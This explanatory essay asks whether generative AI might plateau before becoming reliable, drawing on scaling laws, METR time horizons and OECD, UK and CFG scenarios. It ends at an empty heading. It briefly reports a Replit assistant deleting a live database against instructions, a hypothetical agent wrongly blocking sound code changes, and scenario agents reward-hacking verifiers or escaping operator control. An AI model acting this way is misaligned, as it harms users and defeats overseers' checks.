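# Could generative AI stop improving before it becomes reliable?

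## What would count as a plateau?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, code or other material on request. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They have improved quickly since about 2019, and companies and governments have made plans that depend on further improvement. A plateau would be a lasting halt in that improvement, or a slowdown sharp enough to upset those plans. Kemp (2025) set out this worry for the European Parliament's research service in *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?* In an OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) treated a halt at roughly 2025 levels as one of four plausible futures.

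A plateau would be a problem if it came while models still made too many errors for people to trust them with most work. Judging how likely that is requires some knowledge of how developers build models and why the same model can get a task right one time and wrong the next.

### Building and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. It processes text as tokens, chunks about the size of a word or part of a word. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token in passages from an enormous collection of text. They compare each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjust every parameter slightly to make that token more probable, repeating this over trillions of tokens. They don't enter facts or grammar by hand. Kemp describes the result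 as a map of the statistical relationships among tokens. For about a decade, developers improved models mainly by increasing the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power together. They were guided by scaling laws, which are formulas, based on measurements, that relate those quantities to prediction error.

A model that predicts text fluently can still be bad at solving problems. Since 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models, developers have therefore put much more work into reasoning training. They give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as an equation or a program with tests, and let it write out many attempts step by step. Through reinforcement learning, attempts that reach the correct answer earn a reward (some developers also reward correct steps along the way), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make similar work more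 likely. But Hobbs and colleagues pointed out that progress is likely to be fastest where answers are easy to check, and that the gains seem to carry over to other kinds of work less well than gains from pre-training do.

Reasoning also makes each answer take more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. A model that writes three pages of working before it answers a geometry question uses far more than one that answers in a line.

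A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and run it in a loop. A program gives the model a goal, and the model outputs an action ("open this file"). The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next action. This continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out. An agent fixing a software bug may repeat this loop dozens of times, with each step building on the earlier ones.

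The variation between runs comes from the way the program picks tokens. At every step the model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the program normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each of their test tasks five times, using temperature zero wherever the provider offered it, and outcomes still differed from run to run. This is partly because computers round numbers as they add. The same long sum gives slightly different totals when the order of addition changes, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one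 is picked. The model then continues from different text, and an agent may end up editing a different file.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a lawyer who asks for precedents may receive a plausible name and docket number for a case that no court ever heard. A model can instead abstain, which means giving an output such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. Abstention would be the right response if a user asked for the birthday of a village councillor whom the training data never mentioned. But it is easy to overdo, and a model that always abstained would be useless even though it never hallucinated.

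To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable signal of its own uncertainty. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical software team that lets a poorly calibrated coding agent block any change it flags as faulty with more than 85% confidence. The team then discovers that the agent's 90%-confidence warnings are correct only 55% of the time, after it has already held up dozens of sound changes. Even a well-calibrated model may not provide a useful signal. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help users tell which answers to distrust.

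### Capability and reliability

Two models can both average 90% on the same ten office tasks but fail in different ways. An erratic model gets each task right nine times in ten, and nobody can tell beforehand which attempt will fail. A predictable model always gets nine of the tasks right and always fails the tenth, say the one that involves handwritten invoices. A benchmark (a standard test, usually reported as one average score) would rank them equal. But an employer using the predictable model can give the handwritten invoices to a person and leave the other nine tasks unchecked. With the erratic model, somebody has to check everything, and the chance that it completes all ten tasks without an error is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

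The erratic model is the better choice in one situation, when a quick automatic check catches every wrong result. The model can then try again, and a second attempt raises its success rate on each task from 90% to 99%, provided the failures are independent. The predictable model will fail on a handwritten invoice however many times it tries. Unreliability is therefore much less of a problem in work such as programming, where tests can catch many errors, than in work where checking an answer takes as long as producing it.

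Capability is what a model can do in at least some attempts. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it succeeds, and how bad its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues break reliability down into twelve measures. Severity belongs in the definition because a badly formatted reply and a deleted database count as one failure each in an average. A coding assistant from the software company Replit did delete a customer's live database, despite instructions forbidding it.

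One objection is that reliability will come with greater capability, since a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. The objection seems stronger than that for any fixed set of tasks, because a model that averages 99.9% can't be very inconsistent. It is weaker for the job as a whole, because people give models harder work as the models improve, and the averages drop again.

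### Time horizon

Much of the evidence on both properties uses one measure, the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the time horizon at about two seconds for GPT-2 and a few hours for GPT-5.

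*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. The tasks are largely in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent on the same tasks several times, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is much shorter.

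The name misleads people. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon is also not equivalent to a day's work by an experienced employee, because the human comparison is a newcomer with little background on the project.

A time horizon also can't distinguish the erratic model from the predictable one, because it is based on average success. Real models are a mix of the two types, and the horizon doesn't show the proportions. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

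### Three claims that people run together

"AI is hitting a wall" can mean at least three things. It can mean a capability plateau, a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the best models' progress toward doing harder tasks, even unreliably. It can mean a reliability plateau, a lasting halt in improvements to how dependably models do tasks they can already do. Or it can mean that AI is earning less than its investors hoped, which may have little to do with the models.

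Arguments easily slide from one kind of plateau to another. The pessimists Kemp describes start from slow progress on hallucination and similar reliability faults, and conclude that the whole approach is near its limits. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered a study by a 12-member expert panel under a headline that described scaling as "running out of road". The panel wrote that building ever larger models had become too costly and was running short of new high-quality data. It wrote separately that AI "is not yet paying its way". It also expected smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase, so it was forecasting a change of method rather than a capability plateau.

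Each of the three can happen alone. Hobbs and colleagues use passenger aircraft as an example of a capability plateau. Cruising speeds rose fast from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at around 500 knots, but flying kept getting safer for decades, and far more people flew. Something similar could happen with AI. In one variant of the OECD's stalled future, general capability stands still while agents become dependable enough for simple computer work. Even in the main version, businesses keep finding uses for the models they have.

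Reliability would plateau if models learned to do harder tasks but remained as erratic as before on the old ones. This would not necessarily ruin sales. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect.

Returns could disappoint even if models improved on every count, for example if competition between developers pushed prices down towards cost, or if firms took years to reorganise their work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observed that AI keeps reaching the top of new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They attributed this partly to the benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade and are sometimes targeted directly in training. If they are right, some of the economic disappointment does reflect real weaknesses in the models,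 which the benchmarks don't measure.

The three kinds of plateau are distinct, but one can cause another. Larger training runs need investment, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that this investment depends on returns. If models are too unreliable to sell for unsupervised work, investors could stop funding larger runs, and capability could plateau even without a technical limit.

### What would not count

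One weak release would not count as a plateau. Models have different strengths, so a new one can look like a step back on a single kind of test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the research group Epoch AI's overall capabilities index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, it trailed Fable 164 to 167.

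Flat scores would not count as a plateau if models already solve nearly everything in the test, because scores would level off even if the models kept improving. The highest achievable score may also be below 100% because some tasks contain errors. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. METR's task collection also has a limit. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

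A slowdown of a few months is also too short to establish a plateau, because measurement error could hide continued progress. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the error on a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The error ranges of two measurements therefore stop overlapping only when the true values differ about fourfold, which takes two doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found a doubling time of about seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four. At those rates, flat results become informative after eight to fourteen months, or somewhat sooner because errors in the two measurements partly cancel. A convincing case for a capability plateau would need about a year of flat results from several developers, on tests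 where models could still score higher.

People also mistake low performance for a lack of improvement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. That is evidence of how capable the models are, and they could still be improving rapidly.

### The position in December 2026

METR thought that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. But performance was uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from the same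 data that agents failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. Judgement also lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

The evidence on reliability conflicts. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only a small overall improvement, although calibration had become noticeably better. METR, by contrast, finds that 80% horizons are growing at a similar rate to 50% horizons, and expects the same at stricter success rates that it cannot yet measure well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes how well such curves reflect performance outside the tests. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon implied by benchmark results is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI's agents achieve on the company's own work.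 Some of that gap must come from real work being messier than test tasks, so it is hard to tell how much comes from unreliability.

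## What do the published plateau scenarios describe?

The rapid improvement of 2026 may not last, and some public bodies plan for that possibility with scenarios, which are detailed stories about possible futures that officials can use to test their policies. The scenarios are not meant as forecasts, but they make specific claims about which tasks models will do in 2030, what errors will remain and who will have to check the work, and a few of those claims already look wrong.

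### The OECD's stall and slowdown

Hobbs and colleagues based their four scenarios on evidence available up to October 2025, including benchmark trends, and on interviews with nine specialists, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the slowest scenario, "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, with friendlier interfaces and more applications around them. They quickly finish a range of tasks that would take a person hours. But people still have to write detailed instructions, supply the background and review the results, because the models hallucinate and handle unfamiliar problems poorly. The models also lose coherence on longer tasks, rely on notes for memory, and mostly can't learn new skills on the job.

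The OECD scores AI systems on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Systems from late 2024 scored 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory. They scored 2 for social interaction, problem solving, physical manipulation, robotic intelligence, and metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning and knowing how far to trust it). In the scenario where progress stalls, all nine scores are unchanged in 2030.

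Hobbs and colleagues describe several possible causes of a plateau. Larger models and more reasoning training could stop bringing gains, or developers could run short of data or computing power, without a new invention on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, to restart progress. Investors could also pull out, or public caution or government policy could halt development. The comparison with passenger aircraft fits only the technical causes. Airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made higher speeds impractical for carrying passengers. Hobbs and colleagues suggest possible barriers of this kind for language models but don't identify an established one.

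They also describe two variants, each of which raises a single score by one point. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", problem solving rises to 3. Models get better at coding, proving theorems or supporting a medical diagnosis, but the gains don't carry over to other work, and the models still can't combine tasks to reach a larger goal. In "Simple AI Agents", metacognition rises instead. Agents keep track of their own progress well enough to do simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, and harder ones in fields with plenty of training data, such as software. Developers achieve this by getting more capability out of existing models.

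Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons why progress might stall completely. Scaling had shown signs of bringing weaker gains than developers expected, and reasoning training may not help much outside mathematics and code. Progress and funding also dried up in earlier "AI winters", and AI may not make programmers or whole economies much more productive. Against a stall, they argue that some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030, judging by the past, and that even disappointing scaling should bring some improvement. The case against a stall seems stronger to the extent that the causes are technical, because every source of improvement would have to fail at about the same time, whereas a slowdown only requires some of them to weaken. A collapse in funding, however, would hit every source at once.

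The second OECD scenario, "Progress Slows", describes a slowdown like the one in antibiotic discovery, which had a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as researchers ran out of antibiotics that existing methods could easily find. In this scenario, by 2030 AI agents do well-defined computer tasks that would take a person hours or days, and they are about as reliable as people on many of these tasks. They still hallucinate, but their answers to factual questions are usually right. People define the tasks and review the important decisions. AI's language ability rises to 4 on the OECD's scale, and its social interaction, problem solving and metacognition rise to 3. The other five abilities improve by less than a point.

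The main argument for this scenario is cost. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about a hundred times as much computing power as the one before, so progress by that route depends on ever larger investment. But Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons to expect faster progress than the scenario allows. They point to heavy spending on specialised training and data centres, and to the pace of past invention. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

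In the "Progress Slows" scenario, capability grows more slowly but reliability gets noticeably better. This is very different from a future in which models stop improving while people still can't trust them.

### How the British floor rose

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which brings scientific advice into policymaking, has twice written scenarios of slow AI progress. It developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) in 2023, and the government published the report in April 2025. In the report's slow scenario, "AI Disappoints", models in 2030 write somewhat better text but still make mistakes where factual accuracy matters. They struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and they usually need close human oversight. Only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles, such as old IT systems and a lack of skilled staff, use semi-autonomous agents.

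In the scenario, persistent errors delay several prominent systems in 2025, and investors rush out, causing a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups fail. Some of the money goes to fusion energy and quantum computing, which have begun to look more promising, and AI researchers complain that they could fix many of the faults if they had the funds. GO-Science asked whether weak progress might drive away investment, which would slow progress further. By the end of the decade, some companies avoid disclosing that their products use AI, in case they lose sales.

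GO-Science commissioned workshops with 32 members of the public in three places, and they preferred this scenario to the other four, which frightened them more. "Society is still here, and jobs are still here," one participant said. They disagreed about whether it was realistic. Some remembered earlier technologies that had fallen short of expectations, while others expected people to keep pushing for the next breakthrough.

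The 2025 bust didn't happen. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). In this new set, GO-Science replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because it now considers AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It reasoned that even without much better models, developers would find new ways to build existing ones into products. It also reworked an earlier scenario about widely available AI into "Open Frontier", lowering the AI's capability so that this scenario also describes slower progress.

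The two new scenarios differ greatly from the 2023 version. In both, AI systems in 2030 write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and other fields where a computer can check the result. In these fields, they finish tasks that would take an experienced person days. On well-defined office work, they are about as good as a competent human assistant. They have a basic ability to learn after release but don't retain new skills well, and they are weak at original ideas and open-ended work. They are more reliable than the systems of 2026 but "still require intermittent human intervention". GO-Science gives both scenarios the lowest score on its capability scale, but explains that even this score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

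In about three years, the minimum in the British scenarios rose from models that needed close supervision when working with text to models that write nearly all software and need occasional human intervention. Some of the rise occurred because later scenarios start from a higher point, since developers keep the abilities they have already built into a model. But GO-Science also assumed that progress would continue until 2028 before slowing. Neither scenario covers an earlier slowdown.

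In "Slow Burn", progress slows because developers run into limits on computing power, weaknesses in current model designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work. In "Open Frontier", it slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Both scenarios include a market correction in 2028, at about the time progress begins to slow. In "Slow Burn", many start-ups collapse and British growth suffers for a while, but there is no recession. In "Open Frontier", the correction starts when businesses move to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the valuations of the leading developers fall.

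The remaining errors are similar in kind in both scenarios but do much more damage in "Open Frontier". In "Slow Burn", agents sometimes delete emails or documents unexpectedly and can be hijacked by attackers, but defences mostly keep up and organisations limit what agents may do. In "Open Frontier", organisations often give agents considerable access and autonomy. Attackers remove the safeguards from downloadable models, and operators occasionally lose control of agents, some of which cause service outages.

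### A plateau that starts with cheating

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, gives the fullest account of how training itself could produce unreliable agents. "Plateau", one of five stories in CFG's *The future of AI*, begins in mid-2025 with models that are strong in mathematics and code but still invent facts and get everyday physics wrong. Specialised agents catch on in accounting and game development, but general-purpose agents are slow and expensive, and they end up on irrelevant websites.

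Developers have by then used up most of the high-quality text available online, so they turn to reinforcement learning, in which programs called verifiers grade a model's attempts at a task. One verifier might check a calculation, and another might check that an agent has placed the right shopping order. The method works well on narrow tasks, but every field needs its own verifier. Models also often learn to fool the verifier, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent might produce an order confirmation that satisfies the checking script without having bought the right shoes. To save labour, developers have AI agents write the verifiers, but these are often easier to fool than the ones people write.

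More training of this kind improves scores without making agents equally dependable outside the narrow tasks. A trade war and an economic downturn also make it harder to pay for larger models. In the story, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, and developers concentrate on smaller, cheaper models that run on phones and laptops. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI makes one last attempt, using five times the computing power of any earlier public model in a single training run. CFG wrote two endings, one in which the run succeeds and one in which it fails.

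In the first, "A bright winter", the new agent is only slightly more reliable and slightly better at planning. AI shares plunge and several highly valued start-ups can't raise money. But people keep using the tools they have and work around their faults. Doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, and developers add fixed rules that stop scheduling assistants from booking two meetings at once. By 2029 AI is cheap, familiar and widely available.

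The gamble pays off in the second ending, "Decentralised mayhem". FrontierAI's system works consistently on much longer tasks, and four months later a rival releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. The rival holds back the software that turns the model into a dependable agent, but volunteers soon write their own. By December 2027 a research group has found a way past the model's safeguards. Criminals use uncensored copies to automate hacking, and ransomware overwhelms shops, delivery networks and local governments.

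Reliability jumps in 2027 in this ending, so it isn't a plateau. But it reveals an assumption that is easy to miss in the other scenarios, that more dependable AI is good news. Unreliable agents are a nuisance to criminals as well as accountants, and in CFG's story the serious damage starts only once agents can work for long stretches without losing track of the task.

The story's timing was wrong. It is now late 2026, and METR finds that capabilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly. Cheating could still limit agents later, particularly in work where nobody can write a good verifier.

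### What each scenario holds fixed

The published scenarios fix some parts of the future in advance and let others vary, and these choices make their outcomes hard to compare directly.

| Scenario | Slowdown begins | Held fixed | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Stalls" | Soon after 2025 | Capability at about the 2025 level | The cause; investment; public acceptance |
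| Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Slows" | After 2025 | A gradually falling rate of progress | The cause; investment; public acceptance |
| GO-Science, "AI Disappoints" | Mid-2020s | Weak capability and low use; no new UK policy | How soon progress resumes after 2030 |
| GO-Science, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" | After 2028 | Nearly identical capability; no new UK policy | Security, use, jobs and market structure |
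| CFG, "Plateau" | 2026 | A data limit, weak general agents, scarce funding | Whether one last training run succeeds |

The British pair is the most useful for separating the effects of capability from those of other factors, because models in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" can do almost exactly the same things. In "Slow Burn", firms adopt AI about as gradually as factories and homes adopted electricity in the early twentieth century, and AI adds little to economic growth. In "Open Frontier", adoption is closer to the spread of the internet, growth is considerable, and layoffs are common in the most exposed industries. The economic effects of a plateau in capability could therefore vary widely.

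Both British reports deliberately leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies on the scenarios. As a result, some of the harms are worse than a real government would probably allow. The OECD's scenarios include less about society. In "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues allow for funding to either dry up or remain plentiful.

None of these slow scenarios describes reliability levelling off while capability keeps rising, and most of the faster ones don't either. In the OECD and 2026 British scenarios where capability grows quickly, errors also become rare. The closest match is another CFG scenario, "Big AI", in which highly capable agents carry out long sequences of work but make enough mistakes that people must keep supervising them. Because the evidence on reliability is so uneven, scenarios that explore this possibility seem worth developing.

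None of the scenario sets gives a probability for its slow scenario. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign any, and GO-Science puts likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 report. The other two sets offer plausible futures for testing policy. However, the specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly predicted that AI in 2030 would be at the level of "Progress Slows" or the faster "Progress Continues", although some considered a halt plausible and all had low confidence in their predictions. CFG judges that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", since wide use of existing models would already change how people work. That judgment is about AI's effect on society, so it is compatible with a technical plateau.

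### The OECD stall against later measurements

The OECD's stall is the easiest of these scenarios to check because Hobbs and colleagues state it in numbers. They started from METR's 50% time horizon for GPT-5 on software tasks, 137 minutes, and assumed that progress would stop at double that length. That is a little over four and a half hours, though their description of 2030 gives it as 4 hours. On the trend at the time, models would reach that limit in about six months.

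METR's estimate of the horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, according to GO-Science. The margins of error are wide, and wider still for recent models, but even half of 12 hours is above the ceiling. The estimate was also ahead of "Progress Continues", the OECD scenario in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the horizon in that scenario would not reach 12 hours until around the end of 2026.

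"Progress Slows" looks doubtful for software too. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 30% longer than the last, which brings it to two days by mid-2030. They count a day as 24 hours of work, so two days is about 48 hours, more than a normal working week. That is only two doublings above 12 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every four to seven months, models would reach 48 hours between October 2026 and April 2027, more than three years early. It is hard to tell whether they are on course, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

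The February figure is strong evidence against a stall at the 2025 level of capability, at least in software. It doesn't show that the OECD made a bad forecast, because the stall was one of four possibilities and Hobbs and colleagues gave no odds. It also doesn't settle what happened in other kinds of work, such as operating a computer and navigating websites, where their stall has horizons of three and four minutes respectively. GO-Science itself warns that METR's figure doesn't imply the same autonomy across real-world work. Someone who still believed in the stall could argue for the narrow-tool variant, in which models improve at code and mathematics and little else. But even that fits the figure poorly, since models in this variant can't link tasks together over long periods, and a 12-hour software task usually requires something of the kind.

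Progress could still stall later. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off, and both of GO-Science's slow scenarios put the slowdown after 2028. But models would then stop at a much higher level of capability. The OECD's description of assistants that can handle only short, clearly defined tasks would no longer apply, and "Slow Burn" would better describe what such systems could do.

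The measurement is even weaker evidence about a stall in reliability, because a time horizon reflects only average success. In the stalled future that Hobbs and colleagues describe, people who use the models daily supply the context, review the output and catch invented facts. Much of this could remain true of models that work on far longer tasks than Hobbs and colleagues had in mind.

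## Do larger models bring ever smaller gains?

The main argument for the OECD's "Progress Slows" scenario was the cost of ever larger training runs. Researchers can predict fairly well how a larger run will affect a model's next-token predictions, but they are much worse at predicting whether the model will then write a working program or give a correct diagnosis. The best-known argument that larger models can't become reliable at any affordable price depends on how closely next-token prediction is connected to success at such tasks.

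### The formula

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. At each point in a text the model hasn't seen, researchers calculate minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 90% gives 0.11, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. The loss is the average over the whole text. Some researchers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

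The scaling law for computation is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the amount of computation in pre-training, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to their measurements. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because no model can predict with certainty whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". The rest of the loss is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks as C grows. The formula assumes that developers divide the computation sensibly between a larger model and more training data.

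Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the computation then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. Halving it again takes another factor of a million. Larger models therefore bring ever smaller gains in prediction, because each tenfold increase in computation removes the same percentage of a smaller remaining error.

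### How large is the exponent?

The figure of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. Their formula treated the whole loss as reducible. They knew that this couldn't hold forever, because language is never fully predictable, and they made a very rough guess that the trend would break down by the time the loss fell to about 1.7.

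Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A₁/N^a + A₂/D^b

They concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that the amount of text should double whenever model size doubles. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

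If developers follow that advice, the two formulas agree, with α equal to ab/(a + b). In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) calculated an exponent of 0.155 from the original constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in how Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted their curve, and the revised constants raise the exponent to 0.178. At these values, ten times the computation cuts the reducible error by 30–34%, and halving that error takes 50 to 90 times the computation.

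That is a long way from a million, but the measurements conflict much less than the exponents suggest. Pearce and Song used the later formula to generate artificial results for models as small as those in the 2020 study. When they fitted a curve without a floor to these results, the exponent was 0.066–0.069. The small exponent therefore comes largely from using small models, counting parameters differently and leaving out the floor. The higher exponents are the better guide to the error that developers can reduce. They imply that a hundredfold increase, about one GPT generation, would cut that error by slightly more than half.

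### The argument that reliability is unaffordable

Coveney and Succi (2025), who specialize in scientific computing, examined scaling laws in *The wall confronting large language models*. Researchers in their field routinely ask how much extra work it takes to make a calculation more accurate. Coveney and Succi treated a language model's loss like a calculation's error, assumed that it could in principle fall to zero, and took 0.1 as an optimistic scaling exponent.

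If error is proportional to resources raised to the power −α, cutting error to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, has an exponent of 1/2, so it needs a hundred times as many samples, which scientists already consider computationally demanding. The factor rises to ten billion at an exponent of 0.1, and to 10^20 at 0.05, the value Coveney and Succi use for power consumption. They concluded that raising language models to the standards of scientific work was "intractable by any reasonable measure".

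| Exponent | Error it applies to | Cut from 10 times the computation | Computation to halve the error | Computation to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Kaplan and colleagues) | Whole loss | 11% | 1 million times | 10^20 times |
| 0.1 (Coveney and Succi) | Whole loss | 21% | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.155 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Loss above the floor | 30% | 90 times | 3 million times |
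| 0.178 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | Loss above the floor | 34% | 50 times | 400,000 times |

Coveney and Succi also proposed a reason for the small exponents. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a nonlinear function, one whose graph isn't a straight line. If the function were linear, inputs that follow a bell curve would produce outputs that do too, and the network could learn very little. The nonlinear function makes learning possible, but it can also produce distributions in which extreme values are much more common. Estimating these distributions takes far more data. In one extreme example, they calculate that matching the accuracy possible with a bell curve would take ten thousand times as many samples. They expect the resulting errors to build up, especially if developers train models on text that other models wrote.

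This part of the argument is more speculative. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that the functions in modern language models guard against extreme values and that the outcome depends heavily on details. They also accept that more data still improves predictions, so the pile-up hasn't yet overtaken learning.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured a kind of error accumulation within single answers. Larger models began their answers with better knowledge than smaller ones but deteriorated more as the answers went on. The evidence on how this deterioration grows with size comes from fairly small models, with up to 14 billion parameters. Much of the problem may also be fixable, since reducing one source of the errors removed 35–74% of the confirmed hallucinations.

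### Does a lower loss mean fewer wrong answers?

Critics of Coveney and Succi objected that a language model's loss has a floor and that developers never expected it to reach zero. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, replied that the gains from scaling are small even with a floor. They calculated an effective exponent, the percentage fall in the whole loss for each 1% increase in resources. Even if the part of the loss above the floor has an exponent of one third, the effective exponent drops to between 0.05 and 0.1 for large models, because the floor makes up most of their loss. They also cited a theory in which the exponent is about 4 divided by the number of independent dimensions in the data. The exponent would be below 0.1 for data with more than 40 dimensions, and they think language has around a hundred.

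Their arithmetic is right, but a small effective exponent isn't necessarily a sign of failure. A forecaster who gives heads and tails 50% each on a fair coin has a loss of 0.69. No amount of computation will lower that loss, so the effective exponent is zero even though the forecaster has made no mistake. In the same way, a language model's effective exponent would fall towards zero as its predictions became as good as possible.

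The floor also makes it impossible to cut the total loss tenfold. If the floor is 1.7 and the loss is 1.9, even unlimited computation would lower the loss by only about a tenth. Users wouldn't necessarily mind, because much of the floor comes from harmless uncertainty about wording.

Other uncertainty does affect whether an answer is right. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a reliability ceiling, which depends on how much of the uncertainty the available context can resolve. An assistant asked to book a table "for Friday" can't know the right time, however large the model is. The user can resolve some of this uncertainty by supplying more context, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself.

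A small change in the average loss can also accompany a large change in how often the answers are right. Suppose one token in a hundred, such as the dose in a paragraph about a drug, determines whether a passage is correct. If the model's probability for the right token at those points rises from 60% to 90%, its error rate there falls from 40% to 10%, but the average loss falls by only about 0.004, or 0.2% of a loss of 1.9. A model could also lower its average loss by getting better at predicting punctuation and style, without giving any more correct doses.

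Coveney and Succi's derivation applies to next-token error, and they don't establish that wrong answers decline at the same rate. But if the failure rate on some task did fall in proportion to the reducible error, making a model fail a tenth as often would take at least 400,000 times the computation, even with the most favourable exponent in the table. Nobody could afford to do that through pre-training alone, so developers would need another method. Coveney and Succi mention one, in which a language model proposes steps and other software checks them.

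### Small falls in loss and sudden jumps in scores

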